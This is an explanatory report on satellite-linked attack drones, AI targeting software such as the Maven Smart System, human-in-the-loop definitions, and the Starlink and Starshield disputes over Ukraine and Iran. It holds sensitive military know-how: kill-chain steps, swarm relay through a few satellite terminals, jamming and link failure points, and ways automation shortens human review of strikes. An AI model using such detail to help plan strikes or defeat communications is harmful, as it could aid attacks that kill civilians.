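# Satellite-Linked Attack Drones, AI Targeting Systems and the Time Left for Human Decisions

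## What are satellite-linked attack drones and AI targeting systems?

A satellite-linked attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive charge, stays connected to its operators by satellite during flight and destroys itself on its target. An AI targeting system is software that analyzes sources such as satellite images, radar data and intercepted messages, flags possible targets, and ranks them or matches them with weapons. The two have separate histories, but both are now used in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Their use in the same war does not prove that they are connected, because an officer can read a position off one screen and type it into another.

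### The drone and its relatives

Newspapers often use "kamikaze drone" for what specialists call a one-way attack drone. One that can circle over an area and search before it attacks is usually called a loitering munition. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, divide these weapons by range in an April 2026 article for Asia Times. Short-range drones, which reach up to about 160 kilometres, include first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot wearing video goggles steers an FPV drone into a vehicle or a trench, and some cost only a few hundred dollars. Long-range drones can strike deep inside a country. Iran's Shahed-136 has a reported range of 2,000 kilometres and costs between $20,000 and $50,000. Russia and the United States build their own versions. American forces first used the US version, LUCAS, in combat on 28 February 2026, according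 to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026).

Such a drone closely resembles a cruise missile, which also flies through the atmosphere to its target and does not return. Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones?*, a primer by a missile analyst, treats the difference as one of degree. The drone has a slower engine, a lighter warhead and less capable guidance, which make it cheaper. The current Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $3.64 million, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a US Navy fact page. That is roughly a hundred times the price of a LUCAS drone, which costs about $35,000 according to a US Central Command spokesman cited in The War Zone's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities*.

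The Tomahawk version that entered service in 2004 already had a satellite link. Operators can use it to redirect the missile in flight, either to one of 15 targets stored on board or to new coordinates, and the missile can circle over an area while they wait for a target to appear. Weapons that cost a hundredth as much can now carry a satellite link too.

Unlike a one-way drone, a reusable armed drone releases its weapons and flies home. The American MQ-9 Reaper, which has a wingspan of 20 metres, carries missiles and bombs and is run by a pilot and a sensor operator. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet describes the usual arrangement, in which a team near the war zone handles take-off and landing and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. Four aircraft with a ground station and satellite link cost $56.5 million in 2011 dollars. An air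 force with a limited number of Reapers can assign a crew to each one in flight, but it can hardly do that for drones it launches by the hundred. The Reaper's camera also survives the strike, so the crew can see what they hit. A one-way drone's video ends at impact, so another sensor has to check the result.

### The targeting software

Decision-support systems are programs that process data and recommend or rank options, while the decision is formally left to a person. They date from the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Early ones ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. One model recognises vehicles in images, another sifts intercepted calls, and a language model may draft the summary. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun,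 2025), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sorts output by whether it describes (flags what is relevant), predicts (forecasts where enemy troops will move) or recommends (nominates a target or suggests a course of action). The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, is a decision-support system.

Wood and colleagues would like to drop the word "AI" from these debates as far as possible, and they have a point, because it covers both software used in a headquarters and the image-recognition program inside a drone. If a program in a headquarters mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher, an analyst sees a wrong entry on a screen, but the same mistake on board a drone that picks its own targets leads it to attack the tanker.

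### From a satellite image to a strike

In military doctrine, targeting means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know of early enough to include in a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with those that are identified too late for the plan or that change after it is made. A moving vehicle or a bridge can fall under either category. The six steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They are nicknamed the kill chain, a term that The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* also uses.

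Here is how the steps might run for a truck that carries a missile launcher through open country. The example is invented.

1. Find. A satellite photographs the area. An image-recognition program, trained on pictures of launchers, flags one truck, and an analyst opens the image.
2. Fix. The analyst asks for a second look from a surveillance drone, to confirm that the truck really is a launcher and to pin down its position. Software lines up the two sets of images and computes the coordinates.
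3. Track. The truck moves off. The surveillance drone follows it, software keeps its position current on the map, and the analyst watches for a mix-up with other traffic.
4. Target. The decision-support system lists the weapons that could arrive in time and puts a one-way attack drone, already in the air, at the top. The commander, with a legal adviser, considers whether the truck is a lawful target, who else is near it and whether this is the right weapon, and then approves the strike.
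5. Engage. An operator sends the new coordinates over the satellite link, and the drone's autopilot turns towards them. If the drone has a camera and the link can carry its pictures, the operator watches the approach and can still call it off.
6. Assess. The surveillance drone films the site. A program marks what has changed, and an analyst judges whether the launcher is out of action. If it is not, the chain starts again.

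A person acts at every step, and the commander makes the most important decision. But by the fourth step, the commander is looking at one truck out of everything the satellite photographed, next to a list of weapons that software drew up. If the program had passed over the truck, nobody would have discussed it. Blanchard and Bruun likewise write that software used to set priorities influences which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on.

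The launcher is an easy case because it is a military object whatever it is doing. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story that links to the work of the AI Now Institute, the target is a man. Software translates his text message, matches his phone to a name and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. The story is fiction by critics of military AI, so it isn't evidence of how often real analysts do this, but it shows how a person can approve each stage of an attack without independently establishing much.

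### Three ways to send the same drone

Suppose the launcher drives off while the drone is still half an hour away, and this time nobody has updated the coordinates. What the drone does next depends on how its operators set it up, and public discussion often fails to distinguish between the possibilities.

A drone with fixed coordinates and no communications link flies to those coordinates and explodes there, even if the target has moved and something else is in its place. Its operator cannot call it off after launch. Shahed-type drones have mostly flown this way, so The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* classes them as true "fire and forget" weapons.

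With a satellite link, an operator can send the drone after the launcher, give it another target or call it off. An ordinary radio would rarely be enough, because it needs line of sight (a clear path between the two antennas), which is often lost within 20 kilometres. Other aircraft can relay the signal somewhat further. Beyond that, operators need a satellite or a mobile phone network. Russia has put cellular modems into some of its Shaheds over Ukraine.

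Photographs that the Pentagon released in late 2025 show two versions of LUCAS, one plain and one with what looks like a swivelling camera on its nose and a small satellite terminal on its back. The War Zone's reading of the pictures fits the Central Command spokesman's statement that the system can operate beyond line of sight. But because the versions differ, knowing that a drone is a LUCAS is not enough to tell whether a person could reach it after launch. A plain drone might still get commands by short-range radio from a better-equipped one nearby. In December 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported satellite equipment in a Russian strike drone as well, the Molniya, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations*.

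Other drones use their own software to pick the target. People decide beforehand on the area, the types of object and how close a match the software must find, and the drone searches for and attacks whatever fits. That may be the launcher that drove off, a different launcher, or a lorry that resembles one. The idea goes back at least to the Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes as the first commercially successful loitering munition. The Harpy attacks radars, which it finds by the signals they emit. Recognising a vehicle by its appearance is harder. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses the term "target profile" for the generalised description that triggers such a strike. Whoever launches the weapon chooses the profile but does not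 know exactly what will match it, or when or where.

The term "loitering munition" does not indicate whether a person or software selects the target. Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* says that human operators have, to date, selected the targets for these weapons, while the ICRC counts some of them as autonomous. Automated steering also causes confusion. With some weapons, such as the small American Switchblade, an operator can mark a truck on the screen and leave the last part of the flight, the terminal guidance, to onboard software. The ICRC does not consider locking on to an already chosen target enough to make a weapon autonomous. This is sensible, because the operator has chosen what to hit.

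### In, on and out of the loop

The common shorthand classifies weapons by the role humans play in choosing targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the US definitions. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation with no further human intervention. States have not agreed on international definitions.

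Under these definitions, the drone with fixed coordinates and no link has a human in the loop because a person selected its target, even though nobody can influence it after launch. A drone with an excellent satellite link may have a human only on the loop, if its software chooses the target and the operator can only veto it. The terms describe who chose the target, but not whether anyone can still change that choice. For a family that has driven into the target area since launch, the ability to change it matters most.

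The label can also change with the weapon's operating mode. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently.

### Why the software is not officially a weapon

Most official definitions count a system as an autonomous weapon only if it applies force to a target itself. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who then decides. The ICRC accepts that such a system might feed information to a weapon, but does not class it as an autonomous weapon as long as a human makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun add a practical reason for the distinction. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something intervenes, while the same mistake by a decision-support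 system leads to harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. They also note that decision-support systems are used in much more of the targeting process than autonomous weapons are, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the line is out of date because the lethal decision is increasingly made in software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones, while the drone just carries it out. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, and the paper calls for the directive to cover such software. Yet its proposed definition keeps the old condition that the system acts "without further intervention by a human operator", so it would exclude software that waits for a commander's approval. Both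 this definition and the official ones therefore depend on whether a human approves, and neither helps much if that person has no time to weigh the decision.

A satellite link can let a person redirect or cancel an attack hundreds of kilometres away, where a drone with fixed coordinates would have flown on. But the same network also brings in images, alerts, proposed targets and more drones waiting for instructions. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single FPV strike in Ukraine, and see software as the only way to run drones in large numbers. If one commander has to approve every strike, sixty proposals an hour leave a minute for each, and three hundred leave twelve seconds. The central question is whether armed forces will use the link to bring human judgement to distant attacks, or whether it will bring more decisions than people can weigh.

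## What does the satellite link make possible, and who can cut it off?

Suppose a LUCAS drone is flying towards a parked missile launcher when a bus pulls up beside it. To turn the drone away, an operator sends a command by cable from the control centre to a ground station, which transmits it to a satellite. The satellite relays it to the terminal on the drone's back, and the autopilot changes course. The drone sends back its position, status and, if it has a camera, pictures by the same route. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi's article *US LUCAS Guided Drones Equipped with Starlink Terminals* describes this route for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

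### How long a command takes

The speed of light sets a lower limit on latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival. A command and its confirmation cover four legs: up to the satellite, down to the drone, then up and down again. Starlink satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres. With one directly overhead, the shortest possible round trip takes

4 × 550 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.007 seconds, or 7 milliseconds.

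Many older communications satellites are in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up, where they stay above one point on the equator. For them, the same calculation gives about 480 milliseconds.

Real links are slower because the satellite is seldom directly overhead, equipment along the way has to process the signal, and the control centre may be on another continent. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre, so 10,000 kilometres of cable add 100 milliseconds to the round trip, far more than the distance to and from low orbit adds. Civilian Starlink users on land mostly see round trips of 25 to 60 milliseconds, and users of geostationary internet services see 600 or more. An encrypted military link may take longer, so the table below also allows for a delay of one second.

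The table uses the speed of the FLM 136, the target drone from which LUCAS reportedly derives. According to Militarnyi, it cruises at 74 knots (137 km/h) and can reach 105 knots (194 km/h). The last two rows show how long a commander has for each decision when approving 300 or 60 strikes an hour.

| Delay | Distance at 137 km/h | Distance at 194 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 7 milliseconds (minimum, low orbit) | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
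| 50 milliseconds (ordinary Starlink use) | 2 m | 3 m |
| 480 milliseconds (minimum, geostationary) | 18 m | 26 m |
| 1 second | 38 m | 54 m |
| 12 seconds | 460 m | 650 m |
| 1 minute | 2.3 km | 3.2 km |

The drone flies more than two kilometres in the minute a commander might spend thinking. Switching from a geostationary satellite to one in low orbit saves about half a second, which hardly matters to someone who has to study a picture and consult a lawyer. For a strike on a fixed or slow target, the ability to make a decision after launch matters more than the link's speed.

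Steering by hand into a fast target is different. Russia's Geran-5, a jet-powered attack drone, can fly at up to 600 km/h, according to *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026). At that speed it covers 8 metres in 50 milliseconds and 80 metres in 480. A pilot trying to ram it with an interceptor drone can perhaps cope with 8 metres of movement, but not with 80.

### What an operator can do after launch

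Operators with a link can redirect a drone, call it off, follow its progress and, if it carries a camera, see what lies ahead. A drone without a camera can report its position to the metre, but its operator won't know if there is a bus in its path. The operator will know to abort the attack only if someone else sees the bus, through a surveillance drone or a satellite, and reports it in time.

Official pictures of LUCAS drones in the Middle East have regularly shown satellite terminals, according to The War Zone's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence*. A video from early March shows one hanging by a cord from a drone that people in Iraq had reportedly found largely intact. These images show that some drones carried terminals, but not that anyone sent commands through them. A pricing dispute provides better evidence that the terminals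 were used. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, a May 2026 Reuters article by David Jeans, describes Pentagon officials arguing that the drones used their connection for only minutes or hours. Their argument suggests that the terminals were switched on, but it doesn't establish what was sent over the link, and nobody has shown publicly how often an operator used it to redirect or cancel a strike.

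A group of drones can share satellite terminals carried by one or two of them. The drones form a mesh network, passing messages to one another by short-range radio as long as they have line of sight. The operator's command goes by satellite to a drone with a terminal, then from drone to drone until it reaches the right one. Reports and pictures return the same way. According to TWZ, a handful of terminals is enough to control a whole swarm from most places on the planet.

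Linking a swarm of twenty drones through terminals on only two of them saves money. At the $25,000 per connection that Reuters reported, connecting two terminals would cost $50,000, compared with $500,000 for twenty. But if the enemy shoots down those two drones, the operator loses contact with the other eighteen. The two connections also have to carry the images from all twenty drones, so the operator may receive only a few of the images. "A human controls the swarm" could then mean that a person approved the attack as a whole without looking at each drone's target.

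TWZ argues that the US military would need satellite communications to keep a human in the loop for long-range swarms. That is true of swarms that receive their targets in flight, but not of drones sent to fixed coordinates that someone approved before launch.

### Where the link fails

An enemy can jam the satellite link by drowning its signal in radio noise. After Iran's crackdown on protests in January 2026, the Trump administration smuggled more than 6,000 Starlink terminals into the country for civilians. As the war intensified, the Iranian authorities confiscated terminals and disrupted others with jammers in major cities, according to a source Jeans cites. Photographs of LUCAS nevertheless alarmed Russian military bloggers. DroneXL's *LUCAS Drone’s Starlink Terminal Alarms Russian Military Analysts* quotes one who called Starlink's narrow beam "virtually impossible to jam" with conventional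 equipment. He was judging from pictures, and he wanted his own side to take the threat seriously. Iran's experience shows that Starlink can be jammed, although a terminal in a Tehran apartment is an easier target than one on a moving aircraft.

The network can also fail without enemy action. During US Navy tests in the summer of 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage cut the connection to uncrewed boats and left them drifting. The Navy lost only some test time, but the same outage during an attack would have left the operators unable to call it off.

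Coverage is uneven for legal as well as technical reasons. When Militarnyi described the LUCAS deployment in late 2025, civilian Starlink service was available in Yemen, Oman, Qatar, Bahrain and Jordan, but was limited or awaiting regulatory approval in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A military contract does not have to follow the same limits, but a terminal within range of a satellite may still have no service, because the provider also decides where its terminals work.

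The link's bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second, also limits what operators can do. New coordinates fit into a very short message, but live video from dozens of drones needs a lot of capacity. TWZ says it is unclear how much LUCAS swarms would need in total, though it notes that Starlink's terminals were designed for heavy use. When capacity runs short, operators are likely to give up video first, even though they would need it to notice the bus.

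The Space Review's opinion essay *When the orbital layer is the kill chain* points out that AI targeting software also gets much of its data from satellites, including images, intercepted signals and positions. The essay overstates this dependence when it says the software would be "processing nothing" without satellites, since aircraft and ground radars also supply data. But an enemy able to attack satellites on a large scale, as the essay predicts China will be, could cut off a headquarters' fresh images and its drones' link within the same hour.

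### Starlink and Starshield

On 1 March 2026, the day after LUCAS first flew in combat, Musk replied on X to a post about the drone's apparent Starlink terminal. He wrote that using a commercial terminal on a weapon violates the terms of service, and that SpaceX shuts down such terminals when it discovers them. He added that the US government operates a separate network, Starshield, which SpaceX does not control.

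Starshield is only partly separate from Starlink. Reuters' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* (2026) reports that Starshield has its own terminals and stronger encryption but relies on Starlink's constellation of more than 11,000 satellites. A person familiar with the matter told Jeans that Starshield terminals can connect both to the commercial satellites and to a smaller, more secure constellation that is also called Starshield. The Pentagon has also bought its own dedicated satellites. DroneXL notes that a Starshield terminal can look just like a consumer model, so a photograph of a drone is not enough to tell which service it uses.

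In October, Musk wrote that the government owns and controls Starshield and that the military or the president decides on any limits to its speed or use. He may be right about who has the authority, but SpaceX builds and runs the satellites, so its engineers are able to restrict the service.

### The price of a connection

The dispute over price began within weeks of the first strikes on Iran. According to two of Jeans's sources and Pentagon documents that Reuters reviewed, SpaceX executives told officials that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000. They argued that an attack drone uses the network much as an aircraft does and belongs in the more expensive aviation tier. The Pentagon replied that the aviation tier's monthly fee was meant for aircraft that fly all month, but it was in the middle of a bombing campaign and agreed to pay.

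Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the story's claims were "not based in reality", and Musk called it false. Neither said which part was wrong. Musk added that someone had improperly used civilian Starlink for military purposes, and he blamed "the company" rather than the Pentagon. TWZ gives a slightly different account, attributing the higher price to a switch from commercial Starlink to Starshield. The exact sums rest on anonymous sources and unpublished documents, but it is hard to read Musk's remark as denying that there was a dispute about how the drones were connected.

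The $25,000 fee is large for a drone that costs $35,000, but it doesn't make the weapon uneconomic. The total of $60,000 is at most 3% of the price of a current Tomahawk by TWZ's estimate of $2 million to $2.5 million, which is well below the Navy's figure. The Pentagon was in a weak bargaining position because Starshield terminals were in use on more than a dozen American drone systems when the war began, and no other company offered a comparable network. TWZ points out that outsiders don't know what SpaceX would have done if the Pentagon had refused, or whether US contracts protect users against a sudden disconnection.

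### When the provider cuts the service

Reuters found that in 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced on Russian positions, Musk ordered Starlink switched off in parts of Ukraine, disrupting an important counteroffensive.

In early 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian forces, which had mounted small Starlink terminals on Shahed-type drones. In January one such drone attack hit a moving passenger train and killed five people, according to DroneXL. SpaceX responded in February by blocking every terminal that was not on a whitelist, a register of approved terminals. DroneXL writes that Russian command and control collapsed in several sectors of the front. TWZ describes the result less dramatically, as large gaps in communications that sent Russian forces looking for substitutes. The whitelist let SpaceX disconnect Russian forces while Ukrainian forces kept using its satellites over the same battlefield.

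In mid-October 2026, another restriction affected Ukraine, this time involving Starshield. Military terminals on fast-moving objects stopped working, and when they soon came back, they worked only up to about 160 km/h. Terminals on trucks and in trenches stayed connected, and those on slow propeller drones could too, but fast interceptors lost their connection.

Accounts differ on who ordered the slowdown. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the Pentagon's leaders had received a message from inside the White House that the service needed to be slowed (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior US official said the president had made no such request, but that denial did not cover others in the White House. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave the order (Meduza, *Did Trump know Musk was about to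 restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?*, 2026), and CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributes the decision to him. Musk pointed to the government, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Washington had given no order and that the provider could decide such things under its terms of service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Ukrainian terminals had not had the military package at the time. Both officials' statements appear in *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest from h.ua.

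Some of these accounts could be compatible. The White House could have sent a message and Musk could have acted on it, since Reuters' sources did not say who implemented the order. But Hegseth's and Musk's versions contradict each other, because each man said the other's side made the decision. Ukrainians had reason to suspect a political motive because Washington was pressing Kyiv at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

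Hallas (2026) reported in *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* that the service was working again by 24 October. On 9 November, Ukrainian units recorded a new speed cap. According to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026), it was set at 161 km/h and covered the whole front line and the Russian-occupied areas. SpaceX denied having changed anything and, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed a technical problem. That explanation is hard to reconcile with what Ukrainian defence ministry sources say, which is that the limit disappears over Ukrainian-held land. Their account is reported in YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026), an overview by a small outlet that mostly collects other media's reporting. The restrictions were still in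 force on 26 November, when the BBC asked Zelensky who was responsible and he said, "Technically SpaceX, politically, I don't know".

How much damage the caps did is also uncertain. According to Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, Ukrainian pilots use Starshield to ram jet-powered Shaheds with interceptor drones and to attack depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Under the caps, some of their drones could fly at only half their former speed. Katola reported that, according to a Ukrainian official, every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the November cap. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found a much smaller effect in October, when Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones fell from 77% to about 74%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong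 despite Starshield problems*.

The two findings measure different things, because missions that depend on Starshield can all fail while fighter jets, missiles and other interceptors still bring down most of the attackers. The October cap was also brief. In late November Zelensky put the interception rate for Russia's fastest drones at about 70%, but by then Russia was launching far more jet drones than in the summer, so the lower rate cannot be attributed to the cap alone.

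### Other networks

Ukraine gets Starshield through a contract with the US government that expires in 2027. Kyiv is urgently seeking talks on a new one, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). It has few alternatives, because the nearest Western rivals, Amazon Leo and the European-owned OneWeb, have far fewer satellites. Both are adding more, but OneWeb's next 32 were due to launch on a SpaceX rocket, according to a headline alongside SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). The European Union is planning its own secure network, called IRIS².

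Russia and China want satellite networks that Americans can't switch off. In March 2026, DroneXL wrote that Russia's Rassvet constellation still lacked a meaningful number of working satellites. But if Ukraine's military intelligence is right about the Molniya drone it described in December, Russia has begun to use Rassvet for strikes. China is building two large low-orbit constellations, Guowang and Qianfan. It already runs the BeiDou satellite navigation system, which Iran's forces used in the war, according to The Space Review. A drone can use navigation signals to find its position, but they don't give a distant operator a video link.

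The Pentagon says its satellite communications office is working with other low-orbit providers. Yet in the week in May when the price dispute became public, the Space Force awarded SpaceX a contract worth nearly $2.3 billion for the backbone of a military data network. It then chose the company for almost $4.2 billion of work on tracking aircraft from orbit (Wolfe, 2026, *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI*). A separate Space Force programme is meant to guarantee access to commercial satellites in wartime. YAC News reports that it has so far signed up only companies that monitor objects in space, and none that carry communications.

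## What does the central targeting software do?

Before a satellite link can send new coordinates to a drone, someone has to work them out. The US military now does much of that work in the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests weapons for striking them. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early contractor but let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, as Pigman recounts in *AI at war* (2026). Palantir, a data company that had some early CIA funding, later replaced it.

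About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026. By September, after the war with Iran had begun, more than 100,000 did, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In October the Marine Corps began giving accounts to more of its personnel, as Vincent reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026). The Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for 2027 to fund Maven and a companion battle-management platform.

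### From 179 data feeds to one strike order

The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Most of it therefore comes from the system's buyer and seller, who are good sources on what the system does but less good on how well it works.

Maven first merges data from many sources. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. These sources can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Many sensors use different data formats, so analysts used to switch between systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said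 his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

By Cukor's rough figures, an analyst has three percent of each hour, or less than two minutes, left after gathering information. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could spend the full hour on one target, or keep to two minutes each and get through about thirty. The software allows either, and commanders decide which.

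Next, computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. People could not do this by hand. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. An analyst then checks the label the software gave the object. CSIS calls this step "quick and straightforward". That speed is useful but risky, because this is when the analyst is supposed to catch errors such as a water tanker labelled as a missile launcher.

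When the user selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons in the area and ranks them by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Those criteria all concern getting a weapon to the target. The map can also show where civilians are, but presumably the user has to weigh that. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to take "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the figure given in September for the number of systems previously needed was "six, eight, ten".

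Ukraine developed a comparable platform, Delta, before the Russian invasion and made it public in October 2022. StrategyPage's *Deadly Ukrainian Delta System* (2026) describes it as a cloud-based system that combines satellite images, radar and drone data in real time, which corresponds to Maven's first step. A shared map is useful even without software that picks out targets or ranks weapons, so this description doesn't show that Delta does either. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, by contrast, are known mainly for proposing targets.

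### What language models add

Palantir connects Maven to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so that analysts can ask questions in ordinary English. Computer-vision models can label a truck but can't answer questions about it. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop courses of action. They can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. For example, an analyst might ask whether any trucks detected near a depot over the past three weeks keep coming back at night.

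Palantir's documents describe several tools of this kind. One answers questions about documents users upload, another provides assistants that can access an organisation's own data, and a third lets staff build new functions without writing code. A fourth helps with the paperwork of sharing intelligence, which is notoriously slow, by providing a searchable library of the rules on what the United States may share with allies. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir showed an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield, receiving proposed courses of action and moving the plan forward in the same window. The demonstration illustrated future capabilities, but it fits what Batir describes.

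Language models make it harder for a person to check the software's output. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it in a few seconds. To check a model's claim about three weeks of truck movements, the analyst would have to go back through the detections, which is the work the model was used to avoid.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's productivity comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

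Probasco and her team at Georgetown University interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise, Scarlet Dragon. In the exercise, troops practise finding possible targets, filtering out those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to units. They begin with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets.

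This compares an exercise with a war, which is much weaker evidence than an experiment in which two teams work on the same targets with and without Maven. Practice targets don't hide among civilians. Satellites, networks and weapons also improved in the twenty years between the two cells, whatever Maven contributed. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details and does not specify whether "performance" means targets per day, time per target or something else. Many of her interviewees had also helped to build the system. Still, the difference in staff is a hundredfold, so even if the comparison overstates the newer cell's efficiency by a factor of ten, 20 people did the work of 200.

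Army leaders hoped units would go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the 20 people each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Faster, but how accurate?

Officials and analysts have made other claims about Maven's speed without a published method. CSIS calls the more than 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold increase. It isn't clear which task the official meant or how the two figures combine. A task that once took ten hours would take 12 minutes if the figures are multiplied, or 40 minutes if they are added.

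Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures don't measure accuracy, because they include mistaken strikes. The first day's total reportedly included a school. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no test results to support this.

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old. A week into Project Maven's first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In figures from 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article from the education company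 DeepLearning.AI. Its accuracy was lower still outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The tests probably used different images and tasks, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Maven deteriorated. Today's models are very likely more accurate than those tested, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in Iran when AFP asked in April 2026.

A single percentage is also a poor guide to what an analyst will see. Suppose images of a region show 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. A program that recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers will flag 45 launchers and about 100 trucks, buses and tankers. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, despite the low rate of false alarms. A careful analyst can remove the false alarms but is unlikely to find the five launchers the program missed.

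Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. Such software should be used this way, but they had the developers' engineers working alongside them, and most of Maven's 100,000 users can hardly have that support.

### From approval to weapon

In the public demonstrations of Maven, a person picks the target, picks the weapon and gives the order. But Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that parts of the process can run automatically, so that a person approves a target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* gives two examples. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed it on from a phone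 or tablet. In the other example, the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile.

Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in Britain, told Janes that a human remains in the loop. She added that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military", which can choose how far to automate within the law. Her account is a supplier's description of its own product and doesn't establish that American forces ran strikes this way in Iran. It suggests that the remaining human steps exist because armed forces want them, and that the software would work with fewer.

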